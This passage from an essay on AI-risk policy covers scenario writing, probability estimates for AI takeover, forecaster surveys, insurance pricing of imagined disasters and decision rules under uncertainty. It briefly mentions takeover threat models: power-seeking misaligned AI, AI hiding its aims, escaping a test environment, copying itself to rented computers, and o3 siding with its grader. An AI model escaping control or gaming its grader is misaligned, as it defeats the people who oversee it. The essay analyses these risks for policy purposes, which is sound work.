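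Suppose someone proposes that the United States should beat China to AGI. A scenario writer has to describe what happens next if the United States succeeds. China could start a crash programme and catch up in a year. The United States might spend that year attacking Chinese computers, negotiating, or getting richer, and each choice leads to a different scenario. The proposal doesn't specify which of these its supporters want.

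Writing a scenario can also test the proposal to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. A writer who follows these workers into new occupations has to explain why AI doesn't learn those jobs too. Without a good explanation, the proposal depends on a comparison with earlier waves of automation, when retraining helped, and that comparison may no longer hold.

The writer should also check at each step whether anyone has an obvious reason to act differently. For example, a government might gain by cheating on a treaty that otherwise looks stable. The AI 2040 team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. It then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The team added a crash programme to develop that technology, which changed its recommendations for what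 governments should do now.

How well a policy works depends heavily on the story it is tested in. The AI Futures Project gives the example of laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that speeds up its research 50-fold and may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does little at that point. But in a story about criminals misusing AI, the courts still function, and the same law could make companies much more careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this. It also accepts that a modest policy can be worth having even if it wouldn't save the world alone, and suggests asking how much the writer had to change the story to make the policy matter.

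Writers can also distort a story without noticing, because they control every character. One commenter on the essay pointed out that real leaders also act out of pride or on a whim, but a government that always follows its interests is easier to write. The AI Futures Project warns that writing a plan out in detail can make its author too confident in it. It recommends outside review and policies that would also work in other plausible futures. A plan is probably bad if its supporters can't write any story in which it succeeds, but one successful story doesn't show that the plan would work in others.

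## Can probabilities be put on threat scenarios?

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI takeover would like to know how likely one is. Even a perfect forecast of when AI will automate research wouldn't give it that probability, since both endings of AI 2027 follow from the same events. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability by multiplying the chances of separate steps, asking experts and good forecasters, and having insurers price imaginary disasters.

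### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He estimated the chance of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion.

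| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
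| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Much of Carlsmith's doubt came from the possibility that people would respond before things went that far. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and smaller failures to serve as warnings before any failure did a trillion dollars of damage. He also thought companies might not need such systems if collections of specialised programs could do the same work.

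Carlsmith called the 5 per cent "highly-unstable". When he put low and high values into the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. A reader who thinks events since 2021 have settled the first two steps and keeps Carlsmith's other figures also gets about 10 per cent.

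Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in such calculations the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People are reluctant to give any single claim a very high probability, so splitting a scenario into more steps lowers its overall probability, even though doing so adds no information about the world. At 90 per cent each, three steps give 73 per cent and ten steps give 35 per cent.

People who estimate a scenario's probability step by step can also forget that each step, if it happens, changes the chance of the next. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong if alignment is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Averaged over both cases, each has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But if the first thing goes wrong, alignment is probably hard, so the chance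 for the second rises to 82 per cent. If that goes wrong too, the chance for the third rises to 89 per cent. Multiplying 50, 82 and 89 per cent gives the correct probability, about 36.5 per cent, which is nearly three times as high.

A catastrophe could also happen without every step on the list. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for other kinds of takeover.

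He had anticipated all three problems. As a check, he regrouped the argument into three steps, gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, as he admits, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also points out that using fewer steps can make the estimate too high, by hiding how many things have to go wrong. The objection is a good reason to suspect that estimates made by multiplying probabilities in this way are too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

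In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the same three steps 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He thought even this was a bit low, partly because he hadn't corrected properly for the multiple-stage fallacy. His figures differ from Carlsmith's by a factor of 1.3 on whether companies will be able to build such systems by 2070, 2.7 on whether safe ones will be much harder to build, and nearly 5 on whether unsafe ones would bring about a catastrophe. The comparison shows that they disagree far more about whether people could keep control than about the pace of AI, though neither total is worth much as a measurement.

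### Asking AI researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median year was 2060. When the question in 2023 was about "full automation of labor" instead, the median was 2116.

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say full automation also requires companies to use the machines, which would justify some delay but hardly 69 years. Even with a single definition, changing how the survey question was asked moved the dates by 10 to 15 years.

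The survey also asked about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, so neither the median nor the mean describes what AI researchers in general believe. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

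The result also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question before the event began, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the slight change in wording and the considerable progress in AI during the two years between the surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

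### The Persuasion Tournament

If people disagree because they know different things, sharing what they know should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 by bringing together specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics with *superforecasters*, people with a record of very accurate short-term predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good estimates.

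The 169 participants argued for four months in four stages. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded accurate forecasts and also arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The two groups stayed far apart anyway. These are their median forecasts for the period up to 2100, from all causes, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

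| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

According to Kauk, the groups' estimates for AI alone differed roughly tenfold. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, although people chosen for their disagreement will differ more than a random group would.

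By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so than the specialists. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

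The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the results do not show that the specialists are more likely to be right about extinction. The specialists were even more over-optimistic than the superforecasters about cheap hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Humanity's survival so far is not evidence for either side, because both groups thought extinction before 2030 very unlikely.

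### Newer panels

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly questioned the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement around 2050 if it happens. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

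These dates are close to the 2023 survey's 2047, but the panel's AGI only has to beat most professionals at most non-physical work, and at a limited cost, so the similarity doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same. The panel also answered half a year before METR found that AI research at Anthropic was speeding up, and its forecasts may already have lagged behind progress. Its median forecasts for the longest task AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, but METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

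In the next survey, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked for separate figures depending on how far AI advances by 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

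| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Readers can combine these figures with their own view of AI progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 30 per cent chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 per cent. A reader who raised that chance to 70 per cent because of the evidence from November would get a risk of 7.6 per cent. A catastrophe of this size could leave billions of people alive, so these are not estimates of extinction risk.

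The panel's superforecasters gave a higher median probability than its experts (70 per cent against 62 per cent) to a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about extinction, where past events are least helpful for forecasting.

Question wording has caused trouble here too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel because of an error in how it had framed a question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The question was about what panel members would later say, not what would happen. Someone who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, but that doesn't mean they see a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress.

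### Pricing imaginary disasters

Surveys usually ask respondents for one probability that covers every route to catastrophe, including routes they have never thought of. Carpenter and colleagues would start with specific stories instead. They want to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the *Lucretius problem*, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. A town makes this mistake if it builds its flood wall only as high as the worst flood on record, since that flood was worse than any before it.

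Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario makes an unimagined catastrophe an imagined one, and insurers can then estimate two numbers for it:

expected yearly loss = events per year × average loss per event

Suppose one kind of AI-assisted fraud has already happened, recurs about once every ten years and costs $2 billion each time, or $200 million a year on average. Suppose also that an AI-caused shutdown of a continent's power grid, which has never happened, would occur once a century and cost $50 billion, or $500 million a year. Together they would cost an average of $700 million a year, not counting disasters that nobody has thought of. An analyst who counts only what has already happened would get $200 million and miss most of the risk.

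Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write the scenarios and a separate group of insurers price them, because writers may come to believe their own scenarios, while insurers can reply that a frightening story is close to impossible. In one of the sample stories, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride. The more precisely a story describes each stage, the easier it is to see where somebody could have stopped the attack, for example by monitoring requests to the AI.

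In their mathematical model, an analyst who ignores imagined events underestimates the risk. But the model assumes that the insurers' figures are correct on average, which is the point in dispute. If the insurers in the example thought the grid attack ten times as likely as it is, they would put the total at $5.2 billion a year, and the analyst who ignored the attack would be much closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues discuss such exaggeration, but their remedy assumes, without demonstrating it, that insurers judge the likelihood of a disaster more accurately the more extreme it is.

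The main precedent cited for asking insurers to assess AI threats is a request from the American government to estimate what a radioactive bomb in Atlanta would cost, but not how likely it was. Insurers know what buildings and medical care cost, but people disagree most about how likely an AI takeover is.

The model also assumes that catastrophes are independent, although a successful attack often inspires more. And a misaligned AI system might deliberately choose a method nobody had imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, though this would make it harder for researchers to learn from one another.

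Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use similar arithmetic to estimate how much AI adds to an existing danger. They have worked mainly on cyberattacks, where

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of its chances of getting through each stage. Suppose 100 groups each try ten attacks a year, and each attack has to get through three stages, with chances of 50, 20 and 10 per cent. One attempt in a hundred succeeds. If each success does $3 million of damage, the yearly total is $30 million. If AI then doubles the chance at the last stage and brings in 50 more groups, the total triples to $90 million, so AI has added $60 million.

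Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage without AI, then ask experts how each number in the estimate would change if a model reached a certain score on a benchmark. The experts give a range as well as a best guess. A computer draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the damage each time. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how uncertain the total is. A regulator could compare the result with a fixed limit. American aviation rules, for instance, require that a failure that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

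This method suits cyberattacks because criminals already carry them out without AI, which provides a baseline for measuring the increase. Murray and colleagues intend it to cover loss of control too, but there is no baseline rate of takeovers. They don't claim that it works for harms that build up through society over time, such as disruption of the labour market. That would exclude much of gradual disempowerment.

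Few people are experts on both AI and a particular danger, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models to supply the estimates, after checking the models against human experts. Kauk's results suggest treating such estimates with caution. In November 2026, Kauk put the 2023 survey's extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models gave between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the surveyed researchers gave. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models had probably learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent judges would be.

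### Do the numbers have any basis?

Deep uncertainty about AI includes events that people can list but can't assign probabilities to, which the economist Frank Knight wrote about in 1921. It also includes events that nobody has imagined, which John Kay and Mervyn King added in 2020 under the name "radical uncertainty". Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities only when they come from past cases or an exact model, and they would find neither behind Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent. The gap between informed people's estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

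Carlsmith replies that people often express "bets" about the future through their actions, even when they make no forecast. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that a government would pay $10 trillion to avoid. On average the programme is worth its cost if the catastrophe has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of happening. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower, even if its ministers insist that no probability exists.

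This reply is weaker than it seems. Turning down the programme implies only an upper limit on the probability, and only if the ministers are weighing expected costs against expected benefits. They may doubt that the programme would work, or they may follow a decision rule that needs no probabilities. The same government might also approve another programme that makes sense only if the chance is above 1 per cent. Even if a decision does imply a probability, that probability may be a bad estimate.

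But a government that avoids numbers still has to judge how serious the risk is, and vague words make its judgement harder to criticise. Carlsmith gives figures mainly because a phrase such as "significant risk" is too vague. Without them, he and Soares could have agreed that the risk was significant without noticing that one of them thought it was 15 times as large as the other did.

The lack of a firm basis for these probabilities matters more for some decisions than for others. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent, even the sceptics in the institute's group of 22 would narrowly support the programme. If the programme cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 5 per cent and only the worried participants would support it. The government would then have no method for deciding which group to believe.

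No real programme is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so a government also needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking forecasters what would happen under different policies. The panel's separate figures for slow and rapid progress come close to this, but they don't show that a law slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10 to 2 per cent. The experts might have imagined that progress was slow because AI had run into a technical obstacle. That world could be safer than one in which only a law held companies back, since companies would have strong reasons to evade it.

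## What can be decided without probabilities?

A government that can't tell whether the worried forecasters or the sceptics are right about AI still has to choose a policy. It could list the futures that could happen, without estimating how likely each one is, and look for a policy acceptable in all of them. Philosophers call this *possibilistic* reasoning. It avoids an argument about odds, but the government still has to decide which futures belong on the list and how much a bare possibility should count.

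### What counts as possible?

In *What's the worst case?*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2010) argues that people can know what is possible even when nobody knows the odds, as in the situations Knight described. His main example is the global climate. He thinks nobody can reliably describe it with probabilities, so scientists need a sound method for identifying the worst case.

Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls a possibility *verified* once somebody has shown that it is consistent with existing knowledge, and *falsified* once somebody has shown that it conflicts with it. A verified possibility may still never happen. Research that Betz cites rules out the most extreme runaway greenhouse effects, so those are falsified. Many possibilities are neither, because nobody has shown that they fit what we know or that they don't.

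By this standard, an AI system breaking out of a test environment is a verified possibility, since it has happened. The possibility of a misaligned system hiding its aims until it can defeat everyone has been neither verified nor falsified. The takeover stories so far don't verify it, because they rely on abilities no existing system has shown.

A planner who counts only verified possibilities will leave out any catastrophe that nobody has worked through, but counting everything that nobody has falsified produces a very long list, much of it fantasy. Betz would tell decision-makers which possibilities have been verified and which have merely not been falsified, though he accepts that this makes the standard rules of rational choice harder to apply.

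The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that writers on precaution, despite their many disagreements, all want precautions only against realistic possibilities. Hopster also says that possibilities with no serious chance of coming true distract futurists. Deciding which possibilities are "realistic", like deciding which are "plausible", may still require judging how probable they are.

### In defence of worst cases

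In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) argues that worrying about unlikely disasters can be rational. Airline passengers board because crashes are rare, but they also know what would happen to them in one, and Clarke thinks it reasonable to consider both the probability and the consequences. The book, finished before Hurricane Katrina, described the flooding of New Orleans. Engineers knew how to prevent the flood, and social scientists knew how many people would stay behind. Because Clarke calls the disaster predictable, the example supports acting on warnings more than it supports setting probabilities aside.

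Clarke also points out that people buy life insurance although they probably won't die today. But buyers consider the odds as well as the worst case, since insurers set the price from death rates and far fewer people would buy a policy at ten times the price. Clarke accepts this in *Possibilistic thinking* (2008), which offers worst-case thinking as a complement to probability rather than a replacement.

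In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) criticises a cruder version of this reasoning, in which people imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. They ignore what the precaution costs and what they give up by taking it. This is a good objection to banning AI merely because it could kill everyone, but a weaker one to Clarke's practical advice, which is to assume that large organisations will fail in a disaster and to give local people the means to cope. A town can follow that advice without knowing which disaster is most likely.

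### Is the opposite just as possible?

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examines debates about nanotechnology, which some people feared would lead to mind control or to machines that replaced humanity. He defines a *mere possibility argument* as one that concludes people should or shouldn't do something just because it *could* have a certain result.

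Such arguments can be sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to fire it at their own head for fun. "It could be loaded" is reason enough to stop, even with no evidence that it is. The visitor also loses nothing by putting the pistol down.

But people can invent these arguments without limit, because almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson therefore asks whether the same action could just as plausibly have an equally important opposite result. Tiny devices that carry drugs through the body could prove toxic after years of use, but they could also cure diseases better than existing treatments. He also asks whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could nearly any useful technology.

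Some people argue that we should stop developing AI because it could kill everyone, but others can reply that it could also save everyone, for example by stopping a pandemic. Considered only as possibilities, the two outcomes cancel out. Those who want to stop development then have to explain why extinction is more plausible, perhaps by citing the experiment in which versions of o3 sided with their grader. Their opponents can cite progress in medicine. Both sides are then discussing evidence about how likely each outcome is, and Hansson doesn't want his tests to override such evidence.

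The question about other causes has different answers for different threats. Somebody could engineer a pathogen without AI, but an AI takeover requires AI. Hansson's later procedure, in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), also treats a possibility as more serious if it is new, has no limits in space or time, or disturbs a complex system. A takeover would meet all three conditions. Finally, Hansson asks decision-makers to imagine looking back from each possible future and to choose an action they could defend in all of them.

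### Pascal's mugging

If a possibility counts no matter how unlikely it is, anyone who can describe a big enough disaster can control other people's decisions. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people if refused. The stranger needs only a few symbols to write a far larger number, so the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

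In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) gives a version with an offer instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will deliver.

expected gain = (1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

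Pascal always chooses the action with the highest expected value, so he hands over the wallet. Somebody who looked only at the worst case would be even easier to rob, because they would ignore how unlikely the threat is.

One reply is that the stranger might just as well kill people if you pay. This is Hansson's question about the opposite result, and it works for someone who reasons only from possibilities, but not for someone who multiplies probabilities by lives. As Yudkowsky points out, the probability of the killings would have to be exactly the same whether you pay or refuse, because with so many lives at stake the smallest difference would decide whether you should pay. Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities, but many small risks can add up to a large one. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer.

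AI threats mostly differ from the mugging in being far more probable. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's group of 22 put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about one in 800, compared with one in 10 quadrillion for the mugging. People who deny that any probability exists can't use this defence, so they have to show in some other way that a takeover deserves more attention than the stranger's magic. The objection also applies to small contributions, because a catastrophe might be fairly likely while the chance that one more donation prevents it is tiny.

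### Rules for choosing

Suppose a government can press on with AI or slow it down, and considers three futures. These invented numbers represent how good each result would be:

| | AI stalls | Steady growth | Dangerous take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 5 | 10 | −100 |
| Slow down | 4 | 6 | −20 |

An option is *dominated* if another is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) says that nearly everyone agrees on rejecting dominated options. Neither option here is dominated, and the paper finds no single best rule for choosing among undominated options, only reasonable ones.

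*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is −100 for pressing on and −20 for slowing, so under maximin the government slows down. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Betz cites, would use maximin only under certain conditions. One is that people care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, which isn't true of someone who hopes AI will cure their illness.

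*Minimax regret* compares each result with the best one available in the same future. The difference is the regret, and the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | AI stalls | Steady growth | Dangerous take-off | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Slow down | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The government again slows down. But suppose slowing down improved the take-off result only from −100 to −99. Under maximin the government would still slow down, giving up 4 points in steady growth to gain 1 point in a take-off. Under minimax regret it would not slow down, because its largest possible regret would be 1 point, compared with 4 if it did. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative and that minimax regret is less so.

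In *robust decision making*, planners test a policy in many futures, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again. They want a policy that does reasonably well in almost every future, even if it is never the best. The government in the example might look for a third option, such as pressing on while building the means to stop quickly. If that option gave 4, 9 and −22, its largest regret would be 2.

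*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret on a larger scale, comparing policies across 100 models of the climate and the economy. It averages over uncertain quantities within each model but assigns no probabilities to the models. A planner can therefore use probabilities where they are available and do without them elsewhere.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a policy between full speed and a fixed limit. In their model, the regulator doesn't know what an AI company has learned about its technology, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The company can learn by expanding the technology, which is irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping the speed of expansion and adjusting the cap as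 evidence arrives. The regulator also has no reason to abandon this policy later. But the proof assumes a shared starting probability that the technology is dangerous, and the regulator needs that probability to set the cap.

### What the answer depends on

Suppose slowing would not help in a take-off, perhaps because a rival country would press on anyway. Both options then give −100 in that future, and neither causes regret there, since the government could not have done better. The largest regret from slowing is still 4, while pressing on never causes any, so the government presses on. Slowing is now also dominated.

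Adding a future can also change the answer. Suppose the new future is a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop in time, with a result of 0 if the government presses on and −100 if it slows down. With the original three futures unchanged, the largest regret is now 100 for slowing down and 80 for pressing on, so minimax regret again favours pressing on.

Two people could ignore probabilities and use the same decision rule, yet choose opposite policies because they listed different futures or assigned different payoffs. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision-makers must list the possible states of the world in advance, so decision theory covers only known unknowns. Betz credits Hansson with the point that where people draw the line between possible and impossible can matter as much as which rule they choose.

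Expected value depends on the same payoffs, along with the odds. If steady growth and take-off are the only futures, and take-off has probability *p*, then

- pressing on is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*;
- slowing down is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 6 − 26*p*.

The two are equal when 84*p* = 4, or *p* is about 4.8 per cent. Above that, slowing is better. The government therefore needs to know only whether *p* is above or below 4.8 per cent. A range entirely above or below that threshold would be enough. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) describes such imprecise probabilities as an intermediate step between probabilities and bare possibilities. But a range as wide as the estimates in the group of 22 would include the threshold, so the government still couldn't tell which option is better.

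Under minimax regret, the government would slow down even if the chance of a take-off were one in a billion. Doing without probabilities is therefore not neutral. With these payoffs, it leads to the same decision as maximising expected value with a take-off probability above 4.8 per cent.

### Forecasts as material for scenarios

In RAND's 2026 study of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend a less formal approach. Officials would use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as single dates to plan around. They would prepare for plausible AI futures that would have large consequences and for which the government is unprepared, just as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

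A common argument for preparing early is that it wastes a little money if powerful AI arrives late, while preparing late could be disastrous if it arrives early. Sarma and colleagues reply that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Poorly designed rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, restrict open-source development, hold back AI that would help with defence, and discourage inventions, a loss nobody can count. In the example, these harms belong in the "slow down" row and would reverse the result if they were large enough.

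Sarma and colleagues start with investments that would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Other policies, such as strict near-term safety rules, depend on when it arrives. Governments should state the arrival date they are assuming and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider it. One example of such evidence is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, which is not far beyond METR's November estimate of a work week.

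Sarma and colleagues would match the timing of a response to the problem. They say governments should act on a dangerous capability when a system first demonstrates it, but can wait for measurable job losses before expanding help for workers, provided they have set up the programmes beforehand. They don't recommend automatic tripwires, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each one meant.

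This is sensible advice about preparation, but it doesn't settle the hardest choice, which is whether a government should slow AI down, because measures such as testing laboratories are useful either way. Sarma and colleagues also concede that much of the preparation would come too late if the shortest forecasts were right.

### Choosing crises for variety

Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without having symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) concludes that governments should build abilities they would need in many crises instead of preparing for the most likely one. Without knowing how likely an unreleased model is to copy itself to rented computers, officials can work out who would notice,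 which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order the computers shut down.

The researchers chose scenarios for variety over likelihood. They wanted to avoid the bias in an earlier American set of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. They considered loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they picked three features with two possible values each and looked for scenarios that covered all eight combinations. The features for loss of control were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible and whether the AI had improved itself.

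They then listed 65 government capabilities, such as cutting an AI system off from computing power. For each scenario they asked whether a capability would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether it had a substitute. They also rated how much it would help and what harm it might do. They had time to rate only 13 capabilities, so the results mainly illustrate the method.

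Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. If a fuller study confirmed this, governments could start work on these before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But one rule counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of the scenarios, and containing the deployment of an AI system met it in 32 per cent. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail.

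The rankings depend on the share of scenarios in which a capability helps, so every scenario has the same weight. Adding ten cyberattack scenarios would raise the ranking of defences against cyberattacks, even if the risk of an attack had not changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this hidden weighting, and add that explicit weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid. They also chose the more severe scenarios when several fitted the same combination. Every scenario in their set is compatible with at least two of the British government's five futures, but most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so the set is less useful for judging what a government would need if AI progressed slowly.

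## Do detailed stories distort judgement?

A government that prepares for varied crises without asking how likely each one is still relies on people to judge which stories deserve attention, and detail can distort that judgement. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Yet readers often find such a story more convincing than a bare statement of its ending.

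The details of a good story depend on one another. As with the steps in Carlsmith's argument, each one that comes true can make the next more likely, so a coherent story can be much more likely than multiplying the details' separate probabilities would suggest. But a story can never be more likely than its least likely detail, because it can't come true without that detail. This limit is called the *conjunction rule*, and people commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

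### A cause makes an event seem likelier

Even professional forecasters can rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader event that includes it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The more detailed version also received higher estimates in a question about oil, and in one about a flood that was given to 245 students.

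| | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Break in US–Soviet relations, with an invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, with a dramatic price rise | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America, with an earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to ask how likely a break in diplomatic relations would be *after* an invasion. That chance is fairly high, and it raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

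The causal link seems to matter more than the amount of detail. In another test, 58 per cent of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a second, unrelated person, only 29 per cent of a new group made the error.

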